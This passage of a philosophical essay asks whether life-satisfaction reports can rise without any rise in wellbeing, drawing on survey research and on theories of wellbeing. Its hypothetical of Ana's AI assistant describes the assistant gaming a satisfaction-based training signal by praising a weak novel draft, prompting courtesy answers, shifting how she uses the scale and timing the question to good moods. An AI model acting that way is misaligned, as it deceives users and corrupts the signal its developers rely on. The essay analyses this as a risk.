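# Whether a life-satisfaction report can be manipulated without changing wellbeing itself

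## What a life-satisfaction report measures and how an influence can reach it

Life satisfaction is a person's own assessment of how their life is going as a whole. Researchers measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The answer, called a report, is usually a number from 0 to 10. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, close to 90% of its member states also collect life-satisfaction data. Many users of the data take a higher average as a sign of greater wellbeing, the philosophers' term for what is ultimately good for a person.

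Someone who wants to raise a person's life-satisfaction score can improve the person's life, change how they judge it, or change only the number they report. Improving the life looks like help, changing only the number looks like fraud, and changing the judgment looks like something in between. A report-only influence changes the report but not the person's wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, so people with different theories of it will count different influences as report-only.

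### The questions

The life-satisfaction question, one of the two main questions in large surveys, reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) makes it the primary measure of subjective wellbeing, the one to keep if a survey has room for only one item. The notes for interviewers explain that respondents should give a reflective judgment, not report their current mood.

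The other question is the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. They then say which step they feel they are on now. The Gallup World Poll uses the ladder, and the World Happiness Report has ranked countries by it since 2012.

The wording of a life-satisfaction question affects what people think about. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,581 British adults one of five wordings and asked them to describe what the ends of the scale meant. Of the words people used for the top of the ladder, 17.3% came from standard dictionaries of power and money terms. Removing the ladder image cut that share by 6 percentage points, and removing the references to bottom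 and top as well cut it by about 10. The researchers also asked which step people would like to be on. Fewer than a third chose the top of the ladder, which is evidence against the assumption that respondents always regard a higher number as better.

Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, compared the life-satisfaction question with Cantril's ladder using answers from about 197,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, the satisfaction question had the higher average correlation with eleven other self-ratings, which covered happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money worries. That is a good reason to prefer it as a one-line summary, but a weaker reason to trust that it resists manipulation, because the other ratings are also self-reports on a 0 to 10 scale, and anything that changes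 how a person uses such scales could raise all the ratings together.

### From a life to a number

*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999) describes how people arrive at a life-satisfaction rating. They call to mind a picture of their life now and compare it with a standard, which may be an earlier stage of their life, what they had expected, or how other people live. They then fit the resulting private judgment to the answers on offer, and may adjust it to suit whoever is listening. Sometimes people skip the comparison and go by how they feel at the moment.

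This gives four things to distinguish. The life is how the person's life actually goes, and the standards are what they compare it with. The judgment is their own evaluation of how their life is going, whether or not they state it, and the report is the answer they give. A person's picture of their life can be wrong, so their judgment can change even when their life hasn't. People also need some convention about what the numbers mean (their scale use), so the same judgment can lead to a different report.

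An experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe helps distinguish influences on people's standards of comparison from influences on what they are willing to report. Respondents reported higher wellbeing to an interviewer in person than on a questionnaire they filled in alone, but not when the interviewer was severely disabled. Apparently they hesitated to tell a disabled interviewer how well their own lives were going. When a disabled person was instead in the room as another participant, filling in his own questionnaire, respondents reported higher wellbeing, presumably because they compared their lives with his. The researchers observed only the reports, so they had to infer whether each influence changed what respondents thought or only what they were willing to say.

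Researchers disagree about how often people go through all these steps. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, distinguish three models. People may work through the areas of their life one by one, use whatever comes to mind, or recall an earlier judgment. Evidence that answers shift with the context of the question has prolonged this dispute.

### Four views of what wellbeing is

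The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Life satisfaction theories are a later addition and are the most convenient for survey researchers.

According to a life satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in a person's favorable overall judgment of their life. The theory is attractive because it gives each person the authority to say how their own life is going. Its best-known defender, the philosopher L. W. Sumner, adds conditions that a judgment must meet to count.

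Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On this view, a favorable judgment of one's life contributes to wellbeing only to the extent that it is pleasant or leads to something pleasant.

According to desire theories, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. The desired thing must actually happen, so a woman who wants to write a great novel and wrongly believes she has written one has not got what she wanted, however pleased she is. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count, for instance whether ill-informed ones do.

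Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person regardless of what the person thinks of them. Pleasure may be one of these goods, but it is not the only one. A contented person could therefore lack much of what is good for them.

All of these are claims about what wellbeing consists in, not what causes it. Suppose that hedonism is true and a tired man takes a hot bath. The pleasure he feels is part of his wellbeing, but the boiler that heated the water is only a cause of that pleasure. If he says the bath is lovely, his words are evidence of the pleasure, but he could have said the same in a cold bath he wasn't enjoying.

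A hedonist can agree that it is usually good for people to be satisfied with their lives, because satisfaction feels pleasant and satisfied people may sleep better and quarrel less. For the hedonist, though, the judgment that life is going well is only a cause of wellbeing, and it would have no value without pleasant feelings or effects. A life satisfaction theorist thinks it would still be valuable. The judgment, its effects and the reported score ordinarily tend to rise and fall together, so the disagreement matters mainly when somebody changes one of them without changing the others.

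### Ana's two extra points

Language models have given people a reason to try to influence life-satisfaction reports. Developers commonly train them on people's choices between alternative replies, which favors replies that please in the moment. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. They suggest asking users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, at first to evaluate the system and, "where validated", to train it. For evaluation in studies, they name the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements about one's life as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing.

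This proposal is much more careful than training a model on a single 0 to 10 answer. Anderson and colleagues want other outcomes measured, such as regret and progress toward goals, and explicit limits on manipulation. They don't commit to any one philosophical theory of wellbeing. That is understandable in a proposal meant to win wide agreement, but it leaves open what a validated signal would have to measure.

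Suppose Ana answers 5 to the life-satisfaction question in January, then spends most evenings over the following months talking to an AI assistant. The question occasionally appears in the chat window, and the developer's training process rewards the assistant for higher answers, so the kinds of reply that tend to precede higher answers become more common. Nobody at the company needs to have planned a particular method. In June Ana answers 7. Answers to this question also vary slightly from one occasion to the next for unimportant reasons, but assume that the assistant caused this rise. It could have done so in at least six ways.

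Ana's circumstances may have improved. With the assistant's help, she has found a job nearer home and arranged treatment for her bad back, and she judges her life more favorably because there is more in it to approve of. Most people would readily say she is better off, but a hedonist would still ask whether her days now feel better, and a desire theorist would ask whether this was a job she wanted.

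An influence can also change Ana's report by giving her false beliefs about her life. She is writing a novel, and for months the assistant's replies have described a weak draft as nearly ready for publishers. She reports her satisfaction sincerely and by the same standards as in January, but she is mistaken about how well the novel is going. Existing language models could have this effect. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which language models endorsed users' questionable accounts of their own situations much more often than human advisers did. Ana does enjoy her evenings more than she used to, so it is unclear whether her life has improved or only her opinion of it.

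Lowering Ana's standards would also raise her reported life satisfaction. In January she compared her life with those of her university friends and with an old plan to be running her own firm by forty. After many conversations about gratitude, she compares it with her own worst year, though she still has all her facts right. Standards can change like this without a machine's influence. Schwarz and Strack cite a finding that Americans who had suffered more hardship as adolescents in the Great Depression were more likely to report high wellbeing in old age, presumably because everything afterwards looked like an improvement. Ana's friends might disagree about whether her change is wisdom or giving up. It is also an open question whether she is better off with the easier standard, and whether it matters that the training process favored the conversations about gratitude because they raised her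 answers.

Her mood at the moment of answering is a fourth possibility. The OECD tells survey designers to ask the question early and keep it away from items that stir strong emotions. A chat has no such safeguards, and the question may tend to come up just after an exchange that has made Ana laugh. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied people who talked over a month with AI systems adjusted either to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. Straight after a conversation, people's mood was about 2.5 percentage points better with the relationship-seeking versions than with the others. This advantage shrank over successive sessions, and the month brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing. Ana's good mood is real while it lasts, but whether it makes her better off in June than she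 was in January depends on how much a cheerful quarter of an hour counts.

Now suppose her judgment of her life has stayed the same, but she has started to use the scale differently. In January she used 10 for a perfect life and 5 for "decent". Since then she has read in one of the assistant's replies that people with lives like hers mostly answer 7 or 8, and she now uses 7 for "decent". If a friend asked whether her life had improved since January, she would say no. The new number seems to have done her no good, unless thinking of herself as a 7 cheers her up. An outsider would have trouble telling this case from the one in which her standards fell, because she answers 5 and then 7 in both.

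Finally, Ana may be answering out of courtesy. She privately puts her life at 5 and remembers what 5 meant in January, but she types 7 because she likes the assistant and knows that her answer counts toward its score. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer labeled human than one labeled computer, so courtesy toward machines may be fairly weak. Both studies predate assistants that can converse fluently. Reeves and Nass also asked people to rate the computer, not their own lives, but that difference matters little here because Ana's answer does both. Her polite lie puts her report two points above her private rating, perhaps without changing anything else in her life.

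One route can lead to another. If Ana reports a 7 every week out of politeness, she may come to believe it, and a run of good moods may lower her standards. The training process receives the same two-point rise whatever combination of routes produced it, and a developer who wanted to penalize manipulation would first have to decide which routes to penalize.

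## Life satisfaction theories: the judgment is the wellbeing

L. W. Sumner came to the life satisfaction theory partly by asking what hedonists get wrong about pain. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) recalls that his leg muscles hurt after his first marathon. He writes that he would have felt cheated without the pain, because it reminded him of what he had done. Someone who took the same ache for a sign of returning illness would find it dreadful. Sumner concludes that a pain reduces a person's wellbeing to the extent that it matters to them, which may be more or less than how much it hurts.

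Sumner thinks that a person's life as a whole goes well when they can endorse it by their own priorities. He objects that hedonists deny people this authority by insisting that the more pleasant life is always better, even for someone who would rather know a bitter truth. He also objects to desire theories. If wellbeing were simply getting what one wants, an event on the other side of the world could make a person better off without their ever hearing of it. Sumner thinks that nothing can improve a life unless it affects the experience of the person living it, at least indirectly. A favorable judgment of one's own life seems to avoid both problems, because the person applies their own priorities and is aware of the result.

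The philosopher Daniel Haybron, a critic of the view, explains some of its other attractions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). Someone who judges her life as a whole can take its shape into account, and may count a happy ending for more than a happy middle. She can also give weight to things that matter more to her than her moods. An artist who suffers for her work may wholeheartedly affirm her life, and a life satisfaction theorist can agree with her. Survey researchers quoted in the philosopher Michael Plant's *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025) see a political appeal too, calling the measure "democratic" because people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important.

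In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner describes a happy life in its fullest form as combining a favorable judgment (the cognitive component) with a feeling of satisfaction (the affective component). The two usually occur together, though a person could in principle judge that her life was going well and feel little about it. Plant is unsure what to make of the combination, and argues that the feeling can't be what makes satisfaction valuable. If satisfaction were good for people because it felt good, every other pleasant feeling would be good for them too, and the theory would become hedonism. Life satisfaction theorists have a distinctive reason for valuing the judgment. They want a theory on which, in Sumner's words, "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative". Plant calls this claim subjectivism. He also thinks it makes the theory really a desire theory,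 but his objections to the theory don't depend on that.

### Which influences reach only the report

If the judgment is the wellbeing, then changing Ana's judgment changes her wellbeing. Most of the ways her AI assistant could have raised her report from 5 to 7 work by changing her judgment. These include the new job and the treated back, but also her false belief that the novel is nearly ready, the easier standards she picked up from conversations about gratitude, and the good mood in which she answers. On the basic theory, she is better off in each case for as long as the more favorable judgment lasts.

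The remaining influences are courtesy and scale use. If Ana answers 7 only to be polite, or because she has started to use the numbers differently, her wellbeing is the same as it was in January. These are report-only influences because they change her answer without changing her judgment of her life.

Sumner would exclude some of Ana's gains, because he requires that a judgment be informed and the person's own. The basic theory is still worth examining without those requirements, because adding them leaves some of its problems unsolved.

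Suppose the treatment cures Ana's back, but within a week she takes the improvement for granted and judges her life just as she did before. If only the judgment counts, the cure has done her no good. Sumner would be uncomfortable with this, since he says that any successful theory must find room for the hedonist's account of plain physical pain. Including feelings in satisfaction may help him make that room, but the more weight he gives them, the less the judgment alone determines wellbeing.

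Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, observes that life satisfaction theories need some rule for periods longer than a moment. The obvious rule is that a person's wellbeing over a month is the average of her judgments about how well she is doing during that month. If Ana rates her life 7 for a quarter of an hour after a funny exchange and 5 for the rest of June, her wellbeing for June is barely above 5. Her answer of 7 was accurate when she gave it, but a developer who treats it as a measure of her month will overestimate her wellbeing. So a life satisfaction theorist can object to surveying people at cheerful moments while accepting that those moments count.

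### The whimsicality objection

Several critics think that the theory makes wellbeing too easy to change. Raibley argues that because people's judgments depend on whom they compare themselves with, psychologists could greatly change a person's assessment of her life within a few hours, without a proportional change in her wellbeing. This argument alone won't persuade a life satisfaction theorist, who will answer that the person's wellbeing did rise and fall with her judgment. Plant tries to show why that answer is hard to believe.

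He imagines a person who decides one day that all that matters in life is to have studied some philosophy. This person has studied some, and concludes that life could not be going better. The next day the same person decides that the only thing that matters is being King of England. Not being the King of England, they conclude that life could not be going worse. According to a life satisfaction theory they are right both times, because their own view settles the matter. Their wellbeing has therefore fallen overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest, although nothing in their life has changed except their opinion about what matters. Plant calls this implication whimsicality. (He also objects that infants and most animals can't judge their lives at all.)

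He argues that, if the theory is true, maximum wellbeing would take almost no effort. Instead of finding a better job or falling in love, people who wanted a better life could adopt a view of what matters by which they already had everything. Even those who doubted the theory would have a reason to try, much as Pascal thought that doubters had a reason to bet on God. The effort is small, and if the theory is true, the reward is the best life possible. Hedonism and objective-list theories don't have this implication, because people can't become happy or gain knowledge just by wishing for it.

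The charge about effort is weaker than it looks. Most people can't simply decide to judge their lives perfect, just as they can't decide to believe that it is snowing in the kitchen. Feelings of satisfaction are even harder to produce at will. Plant himself notes that practicing gratitude and other kinds of positive thinking often makes people happier, but not as happy as possible. So if satisfaction includes a feeling, a change of opinion won't take anyone to the top of the scale. But a life satisfaction theorist can't rely on this reply too heavily, because if the feeling is good for people whatever they think of it, they are no longer the authorities on what is good for them.

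Plant traces the trouble to a question he adapts from Plato's *Euthyphro*: is a person's life going well because she judges that it is, or does she judge so because it is going well? Judgments of height are clearly of the second kind. A tall woman thinks she is tall because she is, and changing her mind would not change her height. A life satisfaction theorist has to say that, by contrast, judging one's life to be going well makes it go well. Sumner appears to accept this. He writes that when people reassess their lives with better information, "there is no right answer" about how they should react. Plant concludes that the only way to avoid whimsicality is to say that people's judgments depend on how well their lives are already going, and that this means giving up subjectivism.

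Whether influencing Ana's standards changes her wellbeing also depends on the answer to Plant's question. If her life goes well because she judges that it does, a more favorable judgment is itself the benefit. If instead she judges her life by how well it is going, her judgment is evidence of her wellbeing, like the number she types, and an assistant can tamper with either. Lowering her standards would then be a report-only influence, unless the lower standards benefited her in some other way.

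Ordinary ways of talking favor treating the judgment as evidence of wellbeing. Raibley thinks that when people who are basically successful and usually happy get down on themselves for a while, a friend can truthfully tell them that they are doing well. People also look back on months when they were quite satisfied and say that they were really doing badly. A life satisfaction theorist could reply that the friend and the later self are mistaken, or that a person can be doing well at a given time from her point of view then and badly from her later one. Neither reply is absurd, but both are awkward for someone who adopted the theory in order to take people at their word.

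### Can the theory rule out whimsical judgments?

Social scientists have often told Plant that a moral theory only needs to give the right answer in practice, and in practice people don't change their minds overnight about what matters in life. Plant replies that a theory of what wellbeing consists in has to hold for imaginary cases too. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give its users any experience they liked, and many philosophers object to hedonism because it implies that people would be better off plugging in. Hedonists can't answer this objection by pointing out that nobody has built the machine. Plant adds that if the life satisfaction theory is true, people who aren't whimsical ought to become whimsical, because they would be better off.

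The appeal to people's steadiness is also open to a practical objection, because even if life-satisfaction judgments are stable now, that is weak evidence that they would stay stable around an assistant whose training rewards higher reported satisfaction.

The problem also arises for people less odd than the would-be king. In its study questions on theories of happiness, Broadview Press credits Robert Nozick with the point that an unhappy person can change the standards by which they evaluate their life as a whole, and with seeing this as a worry for life satisfaction views. Changing one's standards can be sensible. Ana's plan to be running her own firm by forty may have been making her miserable for no good reason, and dropping it might be wise. But a person can close the gap between her life and her standards by changing either one. If Ana would reach the same judgment by finding a job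 nearer home as by ceasing to mind the commute, a life satisfaction theorist has no reason to think that one would do her more good than the other. Nozick wrote in 1989 that people want a life that "happiness is a fitting response to". A defender of the basic theory can't say that Ana's satisfaction fails to fit her life, since on that theory her satisfaction is what makes her life good for her.

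Some theorists would set rules for how people judge their lives. Plant grants that some rules are compatible with a person's authority over her own life. For example, a theorist may refuse to count a judgment that rests on a contradiction, because nobody has authority over logic. Sumner's requirements can also be seen as rules of this sort, since they concern how a person reaches her judgment and leave open what she cares about. But such rules exclude very little. A consistent, well-informed and independent person could still judge that her life is going well because three is a prime number. Haybron objects that something must be wrong with such a person, and nearly everyone would agree. To exclude her judgment, however, a theorist has to say which things may count, and then she is no longer the authority. Plant compares this to Henry Ford's supposed offer of a car in any color the customer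 wanted, so long as it was black. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, likewise argues that Sumner's account of his requirements leads him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

Rules of this kind also do little about ordinary fluctuations in satisfaction. Raibley gives the example of a man who values eating well and is pleased with that part of his life after thinking about the good grocers and farmers' markets in his city. He then watches a television program full of beautiful Mediterranean dishes and becomes less pleased. He hasn't contradicted himself or acquired any false beliefs, and he values the same things as before. Still, the program seems unlikely to have changed his wellbeing much.

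A theorist might require you to sincerely believe that something matters to you, not just wish that it did. That answers the case of the would-be king if he was only toying with the idea. Plant doubts that it helps with the Paris case, because a person who sincerely believes that her wellbeing depends on the capital of France seems no better off for it. His main counterexample is a gay man who grew up in a deeply religious family and absorbed the belief that homosexuality is immoral. The man would like to stop believing this, but he can't. Plant calls such beliefs vestigial, and thinks that someone like this man should be able to conclude that his life is going well. But if only sincere beliefs count, his life is going badly because of a belief he wishes he didn't have.

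Plant argues that the case creates a dilemma. If people's wellbeing depends on deep beliefs they can't control, it is unclear in what sense they are the authorities on their own wellbeing. If it depends on the beliefs they would prefer on reflection, they can choose whatever they like, and the problem of whimsicality returns.

This dilemma assumes that authority is a kind of control, which a life satisfaction theorist can deny. People are the authorities on whether they like olives, but they can't decide to like them. Similarly, the man's sincere judgment could settle how well his life is going even though he can't choose what to judge. This is a good answer to the charge that everyone could have maximum wellbeing just by choosing it. It is less attractive as a verdict on the man himself, since it implies that he remains badly off because of what his family taught him. It also doesn't protect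 judgments from other people's influence. Ana can't simply decide to think better of her life, but months of conversation might lead her to do so.

The man's case also illustrates that people can have conflicting attitudes toward their own lives. After all her talks about gratitude, Ana may tell herself that she has a good life and still wince at the news of a friend's promotion. Raibley notes that people's conscious assessments can differ from the attitudes their behavior reveals. A survey question records the conscious assessment. If wellbeing depends on the deeper attitude, even a thoughtful and honest 7 could be too high.

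### Being satisfied with a life that is going badly

Haybron raises two objections that Plant thinks a life satisfaction theorist can answer. One is that overall judgments are partly arbitrary, because people care about many things and have no settled way of adding them up. Ana's job is better, her novel is stuck, and she sees less of her old friends. In Haybron's view, a person might reasonably rate a life like this a 4 or a 7, and her own priorities don't determine which. The occasion can affect the rating, so someone can be highly satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being mistaken either time. Plant answers that a subjectivist wouldn't consider this a defect, because if people are the authorities on their lives, they may add up the good and the bad however they please.

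Plant's answer is fair to the theory, but it means that some kinds of manipulation can't be criticized on the theory's own terms. Suppose 4 and 7 are both reasonable ratings of the same life, given the same priorities. An assistant could move Ana from 4 to 7 just by bringing up the right topics at the right time, without telling her anything false or persuading her to care about anything new. According to the basic theory, she would be three points better off, and nobody could point to an error in her judgment.

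Haybron also objects that satisfaction is the wrong attitude to measure. To be satisfied with something is to find it good enough, and people can set that bar almost anywhere. The citizens of one country might be satisfied with anything short of agony, while those of another are dissatisfied with lives that go much better by their own priorities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude. The patient doesn't believe he is better off. He may even think he is doing badly and still be grateful for his life when he considers the alternatives.

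Plant isn't sure what the problem is, so he answers several versions of it. If people don't know where to set the bar, he repeats that it is up to them. If the objection is that satisfaction is all or nothing, survey evidence is against it. Between 96% and 99% of respondents answer life-satisfaction questions on a 0 to 10 scale, and people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them later. Plant says that on a life satisfaction theory, the man who is satisfied with a life he thinks is going badly is inconsistent, because he judges his life to be going both well and badly. He could feel satisfied while judging that his life was going badly, but life satisfaction theorists have always allowed that feelings and judgments can differ.

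This last answer is too quick, because the cancer patient contradicts himself only if being satisfied with a life is the same as judging that it is going well, and Haybron argues that the two are different. A man can think he is doing badly and still gladly accept his life. His acceptance is more than a feeling, because he can give reasons for it. The survey evidence indicates that people can grade their satisfaction and that the grades carry information, but it doesn't settle whether they are grading how well things are going or how willing they are to put up with them. Plant adds that Cantril's ladder refers to the best and worst possible lives, which does sound like a question about how well life is going, but the life-satisfaction question is about how satisfied people are.

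Life satisfaction theorists must say which attitude counts as life satisfaction, and their choice matters a good deal for an assistant that encourages gratitude. Haybron's encyclopedia entry describes Sally, who is satisfied with her life only because she values being grateful for the good things in it. He suggests that a widespread belief in gratitude may explain much of the high satisfaction Americans report.

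For months, Ana's assistant has encouraged her to be grateful. Perhaps she now thinks her life is going better than she had realized, because she had stopped noticing how loyal her friends were and now counts their loyalty as one of the good things in her life. Or perhaps her view of how her life is going hasn't changed since January, but she has come to believe it would be ungrateful to call such a life unsatisfactory. In both cases she answers 7 sincerely and uses the scale as she did before.

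Ana is better off in both cases if wellbeing consists in being satisfied. But if it consists in judging that one's life is going well, she is better off only if she has changed her mind about how well her life is going. Otherwise the assistant has raised her report by teaching her gratitude, which may be a virtue, without raising her wellbeing. A life satisfaction theorist who holds the judgment view would therefore have to count some encouragement of gratitude as report-only influence, along with courtesy and changes in scale use.

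A developer could look for the difference by asking Ana both how satisfied she is with her life and how well it is going by her own priorities. If she had only lowered her standard for a satisfactory life, her satisfaction should rise while her other answer stayed the same. Cantril's ladder would be an imperfect way to ask, since Nilsson and colleagues found that it makes people think of power and wealth. The comparison would also fail if Ana had come to believe that it is ungrateful to say her life is going badly.

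## Hedonism: wellbeing is how life feels

For a hedonist, the life-satisfaction question measures the wrong thing, because it captures what people think of their lives rather than how pleasant their lives are. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defines hedonism as the view that if two people felt exactly the same pleasures and pains during their lives, their lives went equally well for them, whatever else differed. Heathwood explains in *Happiness and Well-Being* that the value of a single pleasure depends on its intensity and duration.

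Ana's answer of 7 is therefore only evidence about her feelings, and it is indirect. The question leads her to consider her novel, her job and her friends, which she may care about for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant her days are. She could therefore rate her life higher or lower than she would if she considered only how pleasant it feels.

Life-satisfaction reports can understate wellbeing as well as overstate it. If Ana soon takes her cured back for granted, a hedonist, unlike a basic life satisfaction theorist, says that she is still better off every morning she gets up without the ache. But her report stays at 5, so a training process that rewards higher reports would not reward the assistant for one of the best things it did for her.

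Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, describes two lives. A single man in his mid-thirties feels depressed when he thinks about his life, but he seldom does, and he mostly enjoys himself with fine wine, extreme sports and casual affairs. A couple with triplets have few pleasures, but they love their children and are hopeful about the future. Skidelsky concludes that the couple are happy and the man is not, so happiness can't be a matter of pleasure. The man would presumably report low life satisfaction, and the parents high. A hedonist has to say that the man is better off, or else argue that the couple's love and hope are pleasant enough to make up for the pleasures they lack. The man's case also suggests a problem with the survey. Answering the question makes him think about his life, which depresses him, so his answer comes from an unusually bad moment.

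### When a changed judgment changes how life feels

A changed judgment can still change wellbeing, because feeling satisfied is pleasant. If Ana compares her life with her own worst year, she may feel content at moments when she used to feel a pang about the firm she never founded. A hedonist counts that as a gain, regardless of why she adopted the easier standard. The new judgment may also change other feelings, for instance if she stops resenting her more successful friends. But it could also do harm, for instance if a woman who has accepted her long commute stops looking for work nearer home and goes on having two dull hours a day.

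The size of the gain depends on how much of Ana's time the judgment affects. Suppose she is awake sixteen hours a day and spends half an hour of that thinking about her life as a whole, which is probably an overestimate. If that half hour now feels two points better on a 0 to 10 scale of feeling, her average for the day rises by 2 × 0.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.06 of a point, while her life-satisfaction report rises by two points.

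Ana's wellbeing has risen as much as her report only if the new judgment also improves the other fifteen and a half hours, which it might do by lifting her mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure argues that people's ordinary background mood, with its small ups and downs, matters more in total to how their lives feel than sharp episodes of pleasure do. So the conversations about gratitude have done Ana a lot of good if they have left her slightly more cheerful all day. But nearly all of the rise is report-only if they have changed only what she thinks when someone asks.

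### Feldman's attitudinal hedonism

The philosopher Fred Feldman defends a kind of hedonism that seems to fit life-satisfaction reports better. He holds that the pleasure that matters is an attitude, being pleased about something, which a person can have without any pleasant sensation. Zimmerman's review of Feldman's 2010 book *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* describes one of Feldman's examples. A woman with severe chronic pain takes a new drug that greatly reduces the pain without ending it. Her sensations are still more painful than pleasant, but she is delighted, and Feldman thinks she is happy.

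Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, sketches how to add up such attitudes. Take everything a person is pleased or displeased about at a moment for its own sake, and give each attitude a number for its strength, with displeasure negative. Happiness at time t is the sum:

H(t) = d₁(t) + d₂(t) + … + dₙ(t)

Feldman's character Bob is pleased to degree 8 that he will soon be at a lake, and displeased to degree 23 that it is motorcycle week in a nearby town. If he has nothing else on his mind, his happiness is 8 − 23, or −15. For a longer period, Feldman takes the integral of H(t), the total over all the moments. In his 2010 book, he adds that a person's wellbeing at a time is directly proportional to their happiness at that time.

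According to *What is Good for Spock?* (2019), a defense of the view, Feldman's list of attitudinal pleasures includes contentment or satisfaction with one's life. So when Ana is pleased with how her life is going, being pleased is itself good for her, even if she has no warm feeling. A hedonist who cares only about felt quality would count it as good for her only if it felt good.

That lets Feldman count only a little more of Ana's rise. He counts only what a person is thinking about at the time. *On Feldman's Theory of Happiness* (2009) quotes him on a resident of Massachusetts who is always pleased to live there, in the sense that he has no complaints and is pleased whenever it crosses his mind. This attitude adds nothing to his happiness while he is asleep. Ana's settled opinion that her life is a 7 likewise adds nothing while she is answering email. She must also take pleasure in how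 her life is going, not just hold a favorable opinion of it. Feldman imagines a woman, Lois, who wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur and is sure that she won't be. She takes no pleasure in the fact, so it doesn't make her happier. If Ana judges that her life is going well but takes no pleasure in it, Feldman would count no gain.

Feldman's theory also counts the time Ana spends being pleased with her life without feeling anything pleasant. If her entire half hour a day were like that, a felt-quality hedonist would count none of it, while Feldman could count the same 0.06 of a point as before, assuming for comparison that the two scales match.

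Critics doubt that Feldman is entitled to even this much. Mason (2007) finds it implausible that a pleasure could have no feel at all, and suggests that taking pleasure in something has a feel of its own. If so, the two kinds of hedonism would imply much the same about Ana. Skidelsky points out that people can be "pleased that" something is so when they merely prefer it to the alternative, as a boy may be pleased to have received only three strokes of the cane. Zimmerman accepts most of Feldman's theory but suspects that being pleased is better for a person when it involves feeling good. These objections are strongest when applied to satisfaction that involves little feeling, which someone might express by ticking a 7 on a form.

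### A milder ending to a painful procedure

If reports are evidence about feelings, we should be able to detect errors in them by comparing feelings recorded at the time with what people report afterwards. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, writes that people looking back on an episode give special weight to its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) describes an experiment in which people did two trials with painfully cold water, one of which continued for an extra thirty seconds in slightly less cold water. Nearly 70% chose to repeat the longer trial, and participants said it had been less painful overall.

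*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the same idea on hospital patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible instrument. The researchers recruited 682 outpatients in 1994 and 1995 and randomly assigned them to two groups. For 345 of them, the procedure ended as usual. For the other 337, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but milder than the earlier part. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so it could not influence how they carried out the rest of the procedure. They never told patients which group they were in.

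Patients rated their current pain once a minute during the procedure by setting a marker on a screen, whose position a computer converted to a score from 0 to 10. After the sedatives wore off, they rated the total discomfort on a 10 cm line and ranked the procedure among eight unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist.

| | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
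| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Later rank among eight experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Final pain and the two later evaluations differed statistically significantly between the procedures, but worst pain, average pain and length did not. Multiplying average pain by length gives practically the same rough total for both, 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the longer one. The longer procedure's slightly lower average is partly due to arithmetic, since adding mildly painful minutes to a more painful half hour lowers the average without removing any pain. A hedonist who adds up pain over time, as Feldman does, should say that the extra minutes made the procedure very slightly worse, yet patients remembered it as about 10% less unpleasant.

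This is close to a pure case of improving a report without improving the experience it describes. The patients remembered the procedure as less bad than they otherwise would have. They weren't being polite or using the scale in a new way, as far as anyone can tell, and they had no false beliefs about what the doctor had done. Their memories still reflected how much pain they had felt, since ratings of total discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, but only 0.10 with the procedure's length.

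A hedonist can still count some later benefits. Redelmeier and colleagues note that memories can be unpleasant in themselves, so a milder memory may spare a patient some discomfort. A milder memory may also affect whether patients return for screening that could prevent cancer. Over the following years, 53% of the patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' histories and findings. So the milder ending may have improved some patients' wellbeing even though it did not reduce the pain they were rating.

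An assistant could come to use the same method without being taught to. If Ana's ratings of her evenings counted in its training, and she rated them higher when they ended well, the assistant would learn to save its warmest replies for the end. Her evenings would get better ratings without being any more pleasant in total. The trial is weaker evidence about her June answer, because there she is judging her whole life rather than a half hour that has just finished. Kahneman thinks people also use biased mental shortcuts to answer questions about general happiness, but the biases may be different.

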